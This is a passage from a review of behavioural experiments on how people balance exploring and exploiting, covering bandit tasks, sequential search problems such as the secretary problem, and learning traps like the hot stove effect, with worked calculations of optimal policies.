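*Be My Guinea Pig* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2009) reduced the planning problem to two choices. Fifty-two students each played 20 rounds, choosing twice per round between a safe payment and three draws from an urn of red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Each red ball paid $5. Players were paired and saw each other's draws, so a player could also learn by letting the partner try the urn.

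If every proportion of red balls was equally likely, three draws were worth $7.50 on average. A player with a safe payment of $8 therefore gave up an average of 50 cents by trying the urn first. The draws were equally likely to produce zero, one, two or three red balls. After two red balls, the urn would be worth $9 for the second choice, and after three, $12. After none or one, the player would go back to the $8. Across all four outcomes, the second choice would be worth $9.25 on average, so the information was worth $1.25, and trying the urn first was better by 75 cents overall.

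This calculation applied when the partner had a safe payment of $12, since that partner had no reason to try the urn. Here, players wrongly kept the $8 in 53% of cases. When the partner's safe payment was only $4, the partner should have tried the urn, and the player with $8 did best to take the money and watch. Players in this position wrongly tried the urn only 22% of the time.

Boyce and colleagues conclude that people undervalue information. Simple carelessness is a poor explanation, because careless people should make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones, and here the more expensive mistake was more common. By the same calculation, keeping the $8 when the urn was better lost 75 cents on average, while trying the urn needlessly lost 36 cents. When the stakes were about $4, players made the wrong choice only 5% of the time with a safe payment of $4 and 2% of the time with a safe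 payment of $12.

However, general caution could produce the same pattern. A player who dislikes risk or ambiguity will lean towards the safe $8 with either partner, which is a mistake with one and correct with the other. Players also had to estimate for themselves how many red balls an urn was likely to hold, and pessimistic players had good reason to avoid it.

### Hudja and Woods's four games

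Hudja and Woods designed their experiment to avoid the problems they saw in earlier ones, and computed the optimal policy for the prior and horizon they had described to participants. They recruited 215 US college students aged 18 to 27 and assigned each to one of four versions of the task, with two or three arms and a known or uncertain length. Each student played 30 games. The table gives the students' average rates, with the optimal rates in brackets.

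| Version | Non-greedy choices | Switches | Choices of the truly best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, uncertain length | 18% (3%) | 12% (11%) | 73% (82%) |
| Two arms, 25 rounds | 19% (3%) | 15% (13%) | 70% (80%) |
| Three arms, uncertain length | 25% (6%) | 17% (13%) | 63% (72%) |
| Three arms, 25 rounds | 30% (6%) | 20% (14%) | 59% (69%) |

People made significantly more non-greedy choices than the optimal policy in all four versions, but they switched significantly more only in the three-armed games. Hudja and Woods calculated that, to make this many non-greedy choices, an otherwise optimal player would have to choose at random in about a third of rounds in three of the versions, and in 42% of rounds in the three-armed game of 25 rounds.

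Random error of this kind cannot explain people's choices when two arms had the same expected payoff and the less-known one was the better choice. A player who chose at random a third of the time and optimally otherwise would pick the less-known arm in about 83% of such ties (67% plus half of 33%), and a player who always chose at random would pick it half the time. People picked it less than 20% of the time when they had chosen the other arm last. Something must therefore have drawn them towards the other arm, which was both better known and the one they had just chosen.

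In the two-armed games, people's overall switching rates were close to optimal, but they seem to have made two opposite errors. They switched after 6% to 7% of successes, which the optimal policy never does, and they seem to have switched too rarely after failures. In the two-armed game of uncertain length, the optimal policy's success rate implies that between a third and two-fifths of its draws are failures. Since it switches in 11% of all rounds, and only after failures, it must switch after roughly 30% of failures, compared with 21% for people.

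The timing of switches shows a similar mismatch. In the two-armed game of uncertain length, people switched in 20% of rounds from 2 to 10, compared with an optimal 25%. After round 25, they switched in 6% of rounds, compared with 3%. The two-armed game of 25 rounds has the same pattern, with 20% against 24% in the early rounds and 12% against 6% later. People thus switched too little when they knew least about the arms, and too much once more switching had little left to teach them. (In the three-armed games, people switched slightly more than the optimal policy even in the early rounds.)

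Hudja and Woods then fitted a large set of decision rules to each person's choices. Among the rules that normally predict a single arm, the optimal policy was the best match for only two of the 215 people. Among the full set, the best fit for 164 people was a model that combines an estimate of each arm's value with a bias towards the arm chosen last. This bias would help explain people's choices on ties and some of the excess non-greedy choices, since people can make a non-greedy choice by staying with an arm as well as by switching.

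Because Hudja and Woods designed the biased models after seeing these data, they ran a further test in July 2024 with 59 new participants. Each played 40 three-armed games of 18 rounds. The biased models best matched 43 participants (73%), compared with 76% in the original experiment.

### A finding of too much exploration

Ding and colleagues conclude that most people explore too much. The October 2026 version of their paper covers 801 participants, including 303 in a preregistered replication. Most played a single game of 100 or 200 choices between two arms, with payoff probabilities of either 0.4 and 0.5 or 0.4 and 0.6. In the main laboratory experiment, the 123 participants chose the arm with the higher average payoff so far in about 65% of rounds.

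Their model gives each arm the score

score = average reward so far + ε / (k + 1)ᵅ

where k is the number of times the person has chosen the arm and ε is random noise that averages zero. A person chooses the arm with the higher score. The exponent α, which here is not a learning rate, sets how fast the noise fades with experience. A low α means that choices stay variable for longer.

Ding and colleagues estimated α for each person and compared it with the value that would earn the most in the same game. A large majority of people were below that value. The tendency remained when participants had practice rounds, played for higher stakes or saw reminders of how many rounds were left.

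The benchmark here is the best α within the model, not the optimal policy. The model also has no term for seeking information. When two arms have the same average, zero-mean noise is equally likely to favour either, so the model predicts a 50% chance of choosing the less-known arm whatever α is. A low α therefore cannot show that a person was seeking information. The estimate of α would also fall if someone stayed with a worse arm out of habit, because the model can only treat those choices as noise.

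Ding and colleagues give two reasons for the low α values. Some extra exploration may be deliberate caution, because an α slightly below the best value reduces average earnings only slightly and makes people less likely to get stuck on the worse arm. But a noticeable share of participants could have earned more and reduced their risk by exploring less, and Ding and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to random error. On that reading, their evidence and Hudja and Woods's both indicate that people choose too variably.

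### Psychological studies of strategy

Psychologists have more often asked what strategies people use than whether they explore too much or too little. Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers (2008), in *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems*, had 451 people play 20 games, each with four arms and 15 choices. Participants' average rewards lay between those of random and optimal play and overlapped with both. They lost reward through poor choices on many trials rather than through a few early mistakes. When the researchers calculated what an optimal choice would have earned in every position that participants reached, the total was close to that of optimal play from the start, so participants kept reaching positions from which they could still do well.

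Steyvers and colleagues then asked which of four models best described each person. "Win-stay, lose-shift", in which a person usually stays with an option after a success and leaves it after a failure, best described about half of them. A few others seemed to guess, and the rest split fairly evenly between the optimal policy and a greedy rule based on each arm's successes and failures.

The optimal policy in this comparison allowed each person to have a different prior. The researchers illustrate the effect of the prior with a game that has two choices left. One arm is untried, one has a success and a failure, one has two successes and three failures, and one has a single failure. The best choice is the untried arm if the player believes good arms are common, the arm with two successes if the player believes poor arms are common, and the arm with one success and one failure for beliefs in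 between. Someone who takes the most familiar arm may therefore be choosing optimally for a pessimist, and that choice counts as optimal under the model. The study shows that people differ a great deal, but it can't establish whether they explore too little on average.

The popularity of win-stay, lose-shift may also depend on which models the researchers compared. In Hudja and Woods's data, a version of this rule at first fit 109 of 215 people best. That number fell to five once they added models with a bias towards the last choice. Steyvers and colleagues did not include such a model.

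Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Psychological models of human and optimal performance in bandit problems*, examined when people switch from exploring to exploiting. Ten participants each played 300 two-armed games of 8 or 16 choices, in which the arms' reward rates were generally high, generally low or evenly spread. The researchers looked at choices where one arm had both more successes and more failures than the other, and counted choosing that arm as exploiting and choosing the other as exploring. Most people explored at first, then switched to exploiting and didn't switch back, much as the optimal policy did.

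This similarity does not show that people explored the right amount, since a person can make a single change too early or too late. The definition of exploring also includes some choices that maximize the immediate expected payoff. In Lee and colleagues' example display, one arm has two successes and five failures and the other has one of each. Under a uniform prior, their expected payoffs are 0.33 and 0.50, so a person with no interest in information would choose the second arm. That choice still counts as exploring because less is known about that arm. This may be why Lee and colleagues' participants appear to explore readily in the early rounds, while Hudja and Woods's participants avoided the less-known arm on ties.

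The Horizon task separates these motives better. Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced it in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore–exploit dilemma* (2014). They found that people increased both directed and random exploration when they had six free choices left instead of one.

The Horizon task also reduces the role of habit, because the experimenters dictate the choices before the first free one, so people have no recent choices of their own in that game to repeat. People then lean more towards the less-known arm when the horizon is longer, which suggests that they value information. Repetition may therefore account for much of the low rate that Hudja and Woods found on ties. But the task compares people in long games with people in short ones, not with the optimal policy, so the increase in directed exploration could still be smaller than optimal.

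### How people can be too variable and still seek too little information

The studies disagree less once the measures are set side by side.

| Study | Task | Benchmark | Measure | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz | Two arms, fixed length | Optimal policy | Myopic choices; draws from the inferior arm | Too little; too much |
| Anderson | Arms of unknown average payoff | Gittins index | Stated index | Too little |
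| Gans and colleagues | Two arms, uncertain length | Gittins index | Fit of decision rules | Unclear |
| Boyce and colleagues | Safe payment or urn, two choices | Best reply to the partner | Wrong first choices | Too little |
| Hudja and Woods | Two or three arms, about 25 rounds | Optimal policy | Non-greedy choices | Too much |
| Hudja and Woods | The same | Optimal policy | Less-known arm on ties | Too little |
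| Ding and colleagues | Mostly two arms, 100 or 200 rounds | Best α in their model | Fitted α | Too much |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Four arms, 15 rounds | Optimal policy with a personal prior | Fit of decision rules | Varies by person |
| Lee and colleagues | Two arms, 8 or 16 rounds | Optimal policy | Change from exploring to exploiting | Similar pattern |
| Wilson and colleagues | Two arms, one or six free choices | None (long games against short) | Less-known arm; variability | Unclear |

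Findings of too much exploration come from measures that count any choice of the worse-looking or inferior arm as exploration, whatever the reason for it. Most findings of too little come from measures where the value of information should determine the response, such as a stated index or a choice between two tied arms. The same person can easily score high on the first kind of measure and low on the second.

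A person can explore far too much by a count of non-greedy choices while giving no weight to information. For example, someone might choose at random in one round out of five and otherwise stay with the last arm unless the other one's expected payoff is at least 0.1 higher. In a two-armed game, the random rounds alone make 10% of this person's choices non-greedy when expected payoffs differ, which is more than three times the optimal 3%. Staying with an arm that looks slightly worse adds to that figure. Yet when the arms are tied and the person last chose the better-known one, they pick the less-known arm only by chance, in 10% of cases, although the optimal policy almost always picks it.

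Random choices produce some information, and Hudja and Woods found that this helps. They simulated players who used the rules that best fitted their participants' choices. Average earnings fell when they removed or reduced either the randomness or the bias towards the last arm while leaving the other in place. Given how participants otherwise chose, their randomness made up for some of the deliberate exploration they did not do. It was an inefficient substitute, though, because random choices are as likely to fall on an arm that a person already knows to be poor as on one worth another try.

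## When do people stop searching if they know what new options might pay?

Someone who stays with a familiar option in a bandit task may undervalue information, but they may also have misjudged that option, forgotten earlier payoffs or guessed wrongly how good the other options are likely to be. Some experimenters rule out most of these other explanations by telling people how likely each payoff is and by fixing an option's payoff once someone has found it. People then need to try an option only once to learn its payoff, and the screen can show every payoff found so far. Exploring is also easy to tell from exploiting, because it means choosing an option the person has never tried.

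*Simple Threshold Rules Solve Explore/Exploit Trade-offs in a Resource Accumulation Search Task* (Sang, Todd and colleagues, 2020) uses such a task, built from a deck of cards. A game lasts 20 turns. On each turn, the player either turns over a new card and scores its value, or clicks a card already face up and scores that value again. Every value from 1 to 99 is equally likely, so a new card is worth 50 on average. The players, 191 psychology students, knew all this and played 30 games each.

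### The optimal threshold

Sang and colleagues found the optimal policy by backward induction, but a simpler calculation gives the same kind of rule. Suppose the best card so far is x and n turns remain, including the present one. Taking that card every time gives nx points. Turning over one new card and then taking the better of the two gives 50 + (n − 1)(x + g) on average. Here g is the average improvement a new card brings, and a card worse than x counts as no improvement. A new card is therefore worth turning over when

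(n − 1)g > x − 50

The left-hand side is the value of information, and the right-hand side is the reward the player gives up now. For this deck, g = (99 − x)(100 − x)/198.

If the best card is a 70, g is about 4.4 and exploring gives up 20 points. With six turns left, the information is worth 5 × 4.4 = 22 points, so the player should turn over a new card. With five turns left, it is worth only 17.6, so the player should take the 70 for the rest of the game.

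The lowest card worth settling for is 82 with 19 turns left, 76 with ten, 67 with four and 59 with two. On the last turn, any card above 50 is good enough. Since this threshold only falls and the best card found so far never gets worse, a player who has rightly stopped exploring never has a reason to start again. The optimal policy is therefore to explore first and switch to exploiting once, sometimes by going back to a card the player passed over earlier, like the 70 in the example.

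### Too many new cards, but low thresholds

Participants explored too much, on 26.7% of turns compared with 19% for the optimal policy on the same cards. They began their final run of exploiting on turn 7.64 on average, about two and a half turns too late. They also switched between exploring and exploiting 1.83 times per game.

Sang and colleagues also estimated the threshold each person seemed to be using. Their model gives the probability of turning over a new card as

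P(explore) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(T − x)))

where T is the person's threshold and s, like the inverse temperature in the softmax rule, sets how consistently they follow it. The table compares the median fitted thresholds with the ones that scored best in simulations.

| Turns | Best-scoring threshold | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 82.0 |
| 3–5 | 81 | 77.7 |
| 6–9 | 79 | 69.9 |
| 10–13 | 76 | 62.5 |
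| 14–17 | 71 | 54.1 |
| 18–20 | 58 | 44.1 |

After the opening turns, the fitted thresholds are too low, so people settle for a mediocre card when another draw would be better. This is overexploitation in the strict sense. As in Hudja and Woods's bandit games, the same people explored too much by one measure and too little by another.

Inconsistency explains how both can be true. The median value of s was 0.13, which allows for a lot of noise. A player with the median fitted values who has a 70 on turn 11, when the optimal threshold is 76, should turn over a new card but does so only 27% of the time. With a 90 on turn 4, the same player should not turn over a new card but does so 17% of the time. Situations like the second are much more common, because the optimal player usually has a good enough card by about turn 5. Any lapse therefore adds exploration on some 15 turns and reduces it on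 only a few.

The low thresholds reduced people's scores very little. When Sang and colleagues applied the average fitted thresholds to the cards that participants had seen, the score was 1,591 points per game, compared with 1,595 for the optimal policy, while participants actually scored 1,528. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from inconsistent choices, although some individuals may have had thresholds far from optimal that the average doesn't show. The estimates for late turns are also less certain, because few players get that far without finding a high card.

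People had little to gain from matching exactly how the optimal threshold changes from turn to turn. In simulations, a fixed threshold of 79 scored almost as well as the optimal policy, and any fixed threshold from 58 to 90 earned at least 94% of the optimal score. When asked afterwards what card they would have settled for at various points, participants on average gave much the same answer for every turn, and even playing by those thresholds would have scored 1,589.

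Practice reduced the excess exploration. After each game, participants saw their own score and what the optimal policy would have earned.

| Games | Switches per game | Start of final exploiting run | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 2.57 | Turn 8.77 | 1,492 |
| 11–20 | 1.54 | Turn 6.90 | 1,539 |
| 21–30 | 1.39 | Turn 6.39 | 1,553 |
| Optimal policy | 1.00 | Turn 5.08 | 1,595 |

Sang and colleagues suggest that people may at first have treated the deck as if its values could change, which would be a reason to keep checking it. With practice, participants stopped turning over cards needlessly and became more consistent, with s rising from 0.11 in the first ten games to 0.28 in the last ten. But they did not hold out longer for a better card in the middle of the game. On a straight-line fit, their threshold on turn 11 fell from about 71 in the first ten games to 66 in the last ten, further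 below the optimal 76.

### Days left or proportion left?

*Sources of suboptimality in a minimalistic explore-exploit task* (Song, Bnaya and Ma, 2019) used a similar design with restaurants in place of cards. Each day, 49 laboratory and 143 online participants chose between the best restaurant they had found so far and a new one. Each stay lasted five to ten days, and participants knew its length. Here too the optimal policy switches from exploring to exploiting at most once, but people switched more often.

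This study also found an error that shows up only when games differ in length. With the same number of days left, people explored less in longer games, and their threshold was lower. Exploring less could be sensible on its own, because a longer stay offers more chances to have already found a good restaurant, but the lower threshold was an error. The threshold followed the proportion of the stay that remained, so with four days left it was higher in a five-day stay (80% remaining) than in a ten-day stay (40% remaining).

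The optimal policy depends only on the number of days left and the best find so far. In the card task, for example, the threshold with four turns left is 67 whether the game began with five turns or 20. Sang and colleagues consider it reasonable for thresholds to fall more slowly in longer games, and a player on the fifth day of ten should indeed be choosier than one on the fifth day of five. But it is a mistake to treat the same remaining time differently because of how much has already passed. A threshold based on the proportion of the game left can be too high in short games and too low in long ones, so this mistake is not a uniform bias towards exploiting.

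### The secretary problem

In the card task, a player who settles too soon can start searching again on the next turn, but in the secretary problem, the choice is final. An employer sees a known number of applicants one at a time in random order, and learns only how each ranks among those seen so far. The employer must accept or reject each applicant immediately, cannot call anyone back, and succeeds only by hiring the best of all. The employer earns nothing just from seeing applicants.

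The optimal rule is to pass over a first batch of applicants and then accept the next one who is better than all of them. Suppose the batch is a fraction x of a long list, and the best applicant appears later, at a fraction t of the way through. The employer hires that person only if the best of the earlier applicants was in the first batch, which has probability x/t. Adding this up over all positions from x to 1 gives −x ln x as the chance of hiring the best applicant. This chance is highest when x = 1/e, where both the batch size and the chance of success are about 37%.

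Darryl Seale and Amnon Rapoport tested this in 1997 by having each person search 100 lists of 40 applicants. Sang and colleagues report that people mostly used a rule of the right form but found the best applicant in only 30% of searches, partly because they stopped too early. Their success rate rose from 26% in the first 50 searches to 35% in the second 50, largely because they searched for longer. Practice led people to explore more in this task but less in the card task.

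Accounts of that improvement differ. *Learning When to Stop Searching* (Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, 2019) cites the same experiment as finding no evidence of learning. In the paper's own study, 6,537 people played an online version with seven or 15 boxes of money. Players saw the actual amounts, which came from the same distribution in every game, but nobody told them what that distribution was. After a few games, their thresholds were close to optimal. Early stopping can therefore disappear quickly when people can learn what good options look like.

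### Free search and costly search

Keeping the task the same and moving the optimum tests more directly for a general bias. *Consumer Search* (Zwick, Rapoport and colleagues, 2001) did this with 97 business students in Hong Kong, who looked for the best flat on a list of 20 or 60. As in the secretary problem, the students learned only how each flat ranked among those they had visited. But they could try to go back to an earlier flat, though the probability that it was still available fell by a tenth with every further visit. The best flat paid HK$10 and any other flat paid nothing. Visits were free for some students, while others paid HK$0.30 per visit on the short list or HK$0.10 on the long one.

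The table shows when students first tried to take a flat. It includes only attempts to go back to an earlier flat, which made up more than 80% of first attempts in every group.

| List and cost per visit | Optimal first move | Students' average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 flats, free | Visit 15 | Visit 11.8 |
| 20 flats, HK$0.30 | Visit 6 | Visit 9.8 |
| 60 flats, free | Visit 32 | Visit 25.4 |
| 60 flats, HK$0.10 | Visit 13 | Visit 21.2 |

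Students searched too little when search was free and too much when it was costly. The journal version of the study, *Consumer Sequential Search*, reports the same pattern. Students responded to the cost, but far too weakly. On the short list, the charge should have led them to make their first move nine visits earlier, but they made it only two visits earlier.

Because of these mistakes, students who searched for free earned 16% less than they would have under the optimal policy on the short list and 21% less on the long one. Those who paid for visits earned 41% less on the short list, and on the long list they lost money on average when optimal play would have made a profit. Experience did not help much either. The timing of first moves did not differ significantly between the first and second 50 rounds, perhaps because students never saw what the optimal policy would have earned.

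Students also reacted to patterns that carried no information. They were more likely to accept a flat that was the best so far if many visits had passed since the previous best, even though the flats came in random order.

### When people stop too soon even though search costs money

The reversal that Zwick and colleagues found does not hold for every kind of costly search. In *Cognitive Models of Optimal Sequential Search with Recall*, Bhatia, He and colleagues (2021) gave people 35 boxes, each holding between 100 and 999 gems, with every number equally likely. Opening a box cost between 1 and 50 gems, depending on the trial, and at the end of a trial the person kept the gems from one box of their choice.

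The optimal policy is to keep opening boxes until one contains more gems than a fixed threshold, where the average gain from opening another box equals its cost. If a box costs 10 gems to open, the threshold is 866. Averaged over all the costs, someone following this policy would open 10.3 boxes per trial. The 46 people analysed in the first study opened 3.9, and the 46 in the second, who saw the gems as pictures instead of numbers, opened 3.4. Both groups searched too little at every cost.

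Bhatia and colleagues explain this by a combination of risk aversion, effort and error. Error can shorten search because one mistaken decision to stop ends it. Suppose someone has a threshold of 900 and makes the wrong decision about a quarter of the boxes they open. Eight boxes in nine are below the threshold, so at any given box they have a 22% chance of stopping wrongly and an 8% chance of stopping rightly. They open 3.3 boxes on average instead of nine, even though they have no preference for stopping early.

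The same sort of inconsistency therefore reduces exploration in the box task and increases it in the card task. A lapse when opening boxes ends the search permanently, but a lapse in the card task usually means turning over one unnecessary card. A researcher who measured only how much people explored could infer a bias towards exploiting from the first task and towards exploring from the second, when both results came partly from noise.

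Random error alone did not explain why people stopped early. A model with the optimal threshold and random error best described no one in the first study and 4% of people in the second. People also seem to have set lower thresholds, and effort is a plausible reason. The experimenters paid for only one trial out of 80, at one cent per gem. In the first study, people earned about 80 fewer gems per trial than the optimal policy, so stopping early cost them about 80 cents over the whole session and saved them from opening more than 500 boxes. Many people would accept that trade. In the card task, by contrast, every game takes 20 clicks however much the player explores, so exploring less saves little effort.

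### Is there a general bias towards exploiting?

People settled too early in some of these tasks and too late in others, whereas a general bias towards exploiting should make them settle too early in all of them. They settled too late in the card task and when they had to pay to visit flats, where the optimal policy settles within about the first third of the game or list. They settled too early in the secretary problem and the free search for flats, where the optimal policy looks at more options first. Much of this evidence fits a simpler account in which people explore for a middling length of time and adjust too little to the task. The task with boxes of gems is an exception, because people stopped too early even when a box cost 50 gems and the optimal policy opened only three.

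Participants who opened boxes stopped too soon even though they knew the exact chances. Some early stopping must therefore have causes other than ambiguity aversion, the explanation that Anderson's experiments favoured. Effort and ordinary risk aversion are possible causes.

The evidence still supports the narrower claim that people often settle for too little at particular moments, as they did in the middle of the card game. In that game, they could see the value of everything they found. Outside such tasks, people have to judge an option from a few experiences, and one unlucky result can put them off a good option.

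## Which experiences make people stop exploring too soon?

When people can learn an option's payoff only by trying it, they tend to stop exploring if new options usually disappoint, even when exploring gives better results on average. They tend to explore too much if new options usually turn out well but occasionally do serious harm. An unlucky first result can also put someone off an option for good, so they never find out it was better than it seemed.

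### A grid of unmarked keys

In *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, Teodorescu and Erev (2013) showed 20 students at the Technion in Israel a grid of 144 unmarked keys. Students pressed one key on each of 100 trials. The first press of any key brought a gain or a loss, and pressing the same key again always paid 0. Each student played two such games and knew nothing about the payoffs beforehand.

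In the "Rare Treasures" game, a new key lost 1 shekel with probability 0.9 and gained 10 otherwise, an average gain of 0.1. In the "Rare Disasters" game, a new key gained 1 shekel with probability 0.9 and lost 10 otherwise, an average loss of 0.1. Someone who knew these odds would keep pressing new keys in the first game and stay with a familiar key in the second.

The students did nearly the opposite, trying new keys in 31% of the last 20 trials in Rare Treasures and 69% in Rare Disasters. Fifteen of the 20 students explored more in Rare Disasters, where exploring lost money, and only two explored more in Rare Treasures. Luck doesn't explain this, because in the earlier trials new keys had earned students an average of 0.08 shekels in Rare Treasures and lost them 0.32 in Rare Disasters.

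Teodorescu and Erev judged exploration against the true average payoffs, which the students had to discover. A student had a 35% chance of finding no treasure under the first ten new keys, and one who found none could reasonably have stopped exploring. The choices in Rare Disasters are harder to defend, because anyone who had pressed 50 new keys had almost certainly hit a disaster.

The errors also differ from undervaluing information. Pressing the same key again gained a student nothing, so the only useful thing to learn was what new keys paid in general. A student who avoided new keys late in Rare Treasures gave up immediate expected reward as well as information.

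### Why small samples matter

Random error alone could produce the moderate amount of exploration seen in the search tasks, because it moves behaviour away from both extremes. Teodorescu and Erev call this the "mere noise" explanation. Noise can narrow the gap in exploration between a game where people should always explore and one where they never should, but it cannot make them explore more in the second game than in the first.

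People can stop exploring too soon when they rely on small samples of past results. Suppose a student's past results from new keys match the true odds, and the student recalls a few of them at random and presses another new key if their average is above 0. With five results, the average in Rare Treasures is positive only if at least one is a treasure, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. In Rare Disasters, it is positive only if none is a disaster, which has probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59. The table gives the chance of choosing a new key for several sample sizes.

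| Results recalled | Rare Treasures | Rare Disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 27% | 73% |
| 5 | 41% | 59% |
| 8 | 57% | 43% |

If sample sizes vary among students, with each size from one to eight equally common, the predicted average exploration rates are 36% in Rare Treasures and 64% in Rare Disasters, close to the observed 31% and 69%. With very large samples, students would nearly always explore in Rare Treasures and hardly ever in Rare Disasters.

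### Constant payoffs and the explorative sampler

Teodorescu and Erev had 20 other students play four games with constant payoffs, to see how much noise remained when small samples could not mislead anyone. Familiar keys again paid 0, and each new key paid 0, +1, −1 or −10, depending on the game. One try of a new key was therefore enough to learn what new keys paid in that game.

Students tried new keys more than half the time at the start of every game. In the last 20 trials, they did so 74.5% of the time when new keys paid +1, 43.75% when all keys paid 0, 12.75% when new keys paid −1 and 16.75% when they paid −10. The size of the loss made no significant difference.

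A misleading sample cannot explain why students explored a quarter too little in the +1 game. They may have been checking whether the payoffs had changed, or forgotten which keys they had pressed. Random pressing also leads to fewer new keys as a game goes on, because fewer remain. But when new keys lost points, exploration fell much faster than it would have with random pressing, so the students must have become less random with experience.

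Teodorescu and Erev combined both influences in a model called the explorative sampler. On each trial, a person either collects data, which the model treats as pressing a key at random, or relies on past results. The probability of collecting data on trial t of a game with T trials is

P(collect) = C^((t − 1)/T)

where C is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from person to person. The probability starts at 1 and falls to about C by the end. For someone with C = 0.125, it is about 35% halfway through.

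When relying on past results, the person draws S results from new keys and S from familiar ones, chooses the kind with the higher average, and then picks a particular key of that kind. The model fitted the first two studies best with values of C spread evenly from 0 to 0.25 and values of S from 1 to 8. A version with very large samples wrongly predicted exploration below 50% at the end of Rare Disasters. A version with no data collection could not explain the high exploration at the start of the games where new keys lost points.

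In a third study, Teodorescu and Erev used the fitted model to predict how 40 new students would play ten further games. In one game, a familiar key gave 1.5 points, and a new key gave 116 with probability 0.05 and −4 otherwise. New keys were better on average, at 2 points, but students tried them on only 37% of trials. In another game, a familiar key gave 9.5 points, and a new key gave 10 with probability 0.95 and −10 otherwise. New keys were worse on average, at 9 points, but students tried them on 70% of trials.

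Across the ten games, the model's predictions correlated with observed exploration at 0.94. This is only modest support for the details of the model, because the simple probability that a new key would beat a familiar one correlated with observed exploration at 0.96. However, that probability does not explain why students explored so much at the start.

In the second half of each game, students chose the better kind of key 66% of the time when the usual result and the average favoured the same kind, but only 32% of the time when they favoured different kinds. Students lost little by choosing the worse kind, since the two differed by only half a point on average. Still, low stakes should make choices more random, not consistently worse.

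These results count against a general preference for known options. Risk aversion, loss aversion and a habit of repeating choices would all have kept people on familiar keys in Rare Disasters. Teodorescu and Erev suggest that underexploration may still be easier to find in everyday life, because trying something new often takes effort and brings no immediate reward.

### The hot stove effect

In the key game, a student who dislikes new keys can recover because they still press one occasionally and learn more about them. Someone who stops trying an option altogether loses that chance. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the resulting bias the hot stove effect. The name alludes to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

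Suppose a familiar restaurant always gives a visitor 6 points of enjoyment. Each meal at a new restaurant is equally likely to give 10 or 4, so it is better on average, at 7. The visitor judges the new restaurant by the average of their meals there so far and keeps going back as long as that average is at least 6.

The new restaurant's meals are worth 7 on average, and a first meal is as likely to be worth 4 as 10. A visitor whose first meal is worth 10 overestimates the restaurant by 3 points but returns, and later meals bring the estimate down towards 7. A visitor whose first meal is worth 4 underestimates it by 3 points and never returns, so the estimate stays at 4.

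It is possible to calculate how many visitors eventually give up. A good meal is 4 points above the familiar restaurant and a bad one is 2 points below it, so a good meal moves the visitor's running total up two steps and a bad meal moves it down one. Let q be the chance that the total ever falls one step below its present level. A bad meal does this at once, while after a good meal the total must fall three steps, so

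q = 1/2 + q³/2

The relevant solution is q = 0.618, so given enough meals, 62% of visitors stop going to the better restaurant, most of them after the first meal. The other 38% keep going and learn that it is worth 7. No visitor overestimates it in the long run.

Denrell and March show that this kind of learning is biased against both risky and new options. The visitor in this example simply follows the averages, but an observer might think the visitor dislikes risk.

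But giving up on a good option is sometimes the right choice. In the earlier example with four choices left and a known arm that pays 60% of the time, the optimal policy abandons the unknown arm if its first trial fails, even though that arm still has a 16% chance of being better. A false belief at the end of a task therefore does not prove that someone explored too little.

According to Denrell and March, people become more willing to try risky and new options if they learn more slowly or less precisely, or remember less reliably. For example, a visitor might start with an estimate of 7 for the new restaurant and use a learning rate of 0.3. A meal worth 4 would lower the estimate only to 6.1, so the visitor would go back. But a slow learner also goes back to poor restaurants too many times.

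Denrell's *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) applies the same reasoning to people's impressions of one another. People tend to avoid new acquaintances they dislike, so bad first impressions last longer than good ones. A bad impression is more likely to change if the two people keep meeting anyway. A later paper by Denrell, *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the theory to people who choose an option less often when it seems worse, but still choose it sometimes.

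Teodorescu and Erev did not find a strong hot stove effect in their experiments, where students responded about equally to rare gains and rare losses. This makes sense because most people kept pressing some new keys. The effect should be stronger when a person can identify a particular option and avoid it for good.

### False beliefs that experience does not correct

*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) studied avoidance of this kind with a computer game called BeanFest. Eighty-eight students saw beans that differed in shape and number of speckles, and decided whether to eat each one. Eating a bean added or removed 10 units of energy, and players lost one unit per trial whether or not they ate. They learned a bean's effect only by eating it. The game showed 36 beans three times each, and players earned 5 cents for each unit of energy they had left.

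Players ate more than 60% of the beans in the first round. Over the next two rounds, they learned to avoid many of the bad beans but did not eat the good ones any more often. In a later test, they correctly classified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones.

We would expect that difference if players wrongly avoided some good beans and never discovered the mistake. Guessing may also explain part of it, since players who assume that any bean they have forgotten is bad will be right about the bad beans and wrong about the good ones.

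Players also judged beans they had never seen, and they gave more weight to a new bean's resemblance to a known bad bean than to a known good one. Fazio and colleagues attribute this to a general negativity bias. This weighting can lead players to avoid beans they have never tried because they resemble bad ones.

In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) use the term "learning trap" for a false belief that persists despite extensive experience. The hot stove effect is one example, and they identify another that comes from attending to too few features.

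Imagine boxes that are either blue or red and either square or round. Opening a blue square box loses 1 point, opening any other box gains 1, and leaving a box closed scores 0. A person who opens a blue square box might decide that all blue boxes are bad. From then on, the person opens only red boxes and never learns that blue round boxes also gain a point. If the four kinds of box are equally common, this person scores 0.5 points per box on average instead of the 0.75 available.

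Blue square boxes always lose, so the original bad result was not misleading luck. The person mistakenly generalised from colour alone. Rich and Gureckis (2015) note in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that research on the hot stove effect had mostly considered a single option whose payoffs varied by chance. Their later experiments showed that people readily fall into the attentional trap, even when experimenters change the task in ways that should help them escape.

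Adults may be more prone to such traps than children. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports three studies in which preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the task's true structure better. Exploring could reduce earnings, however, so the children did not necessarily earn more.

### When a first impression outlasts later evidence

In the examples so far, a bad result drives someone away from an option. A person can also stay with a familiar option because it gives good results so often that they see little reason to check the alternative. To test this, Harris, Fiedler and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Preferences Through Exploitation*, first gave participants the false impression that one of two equally good options was better.

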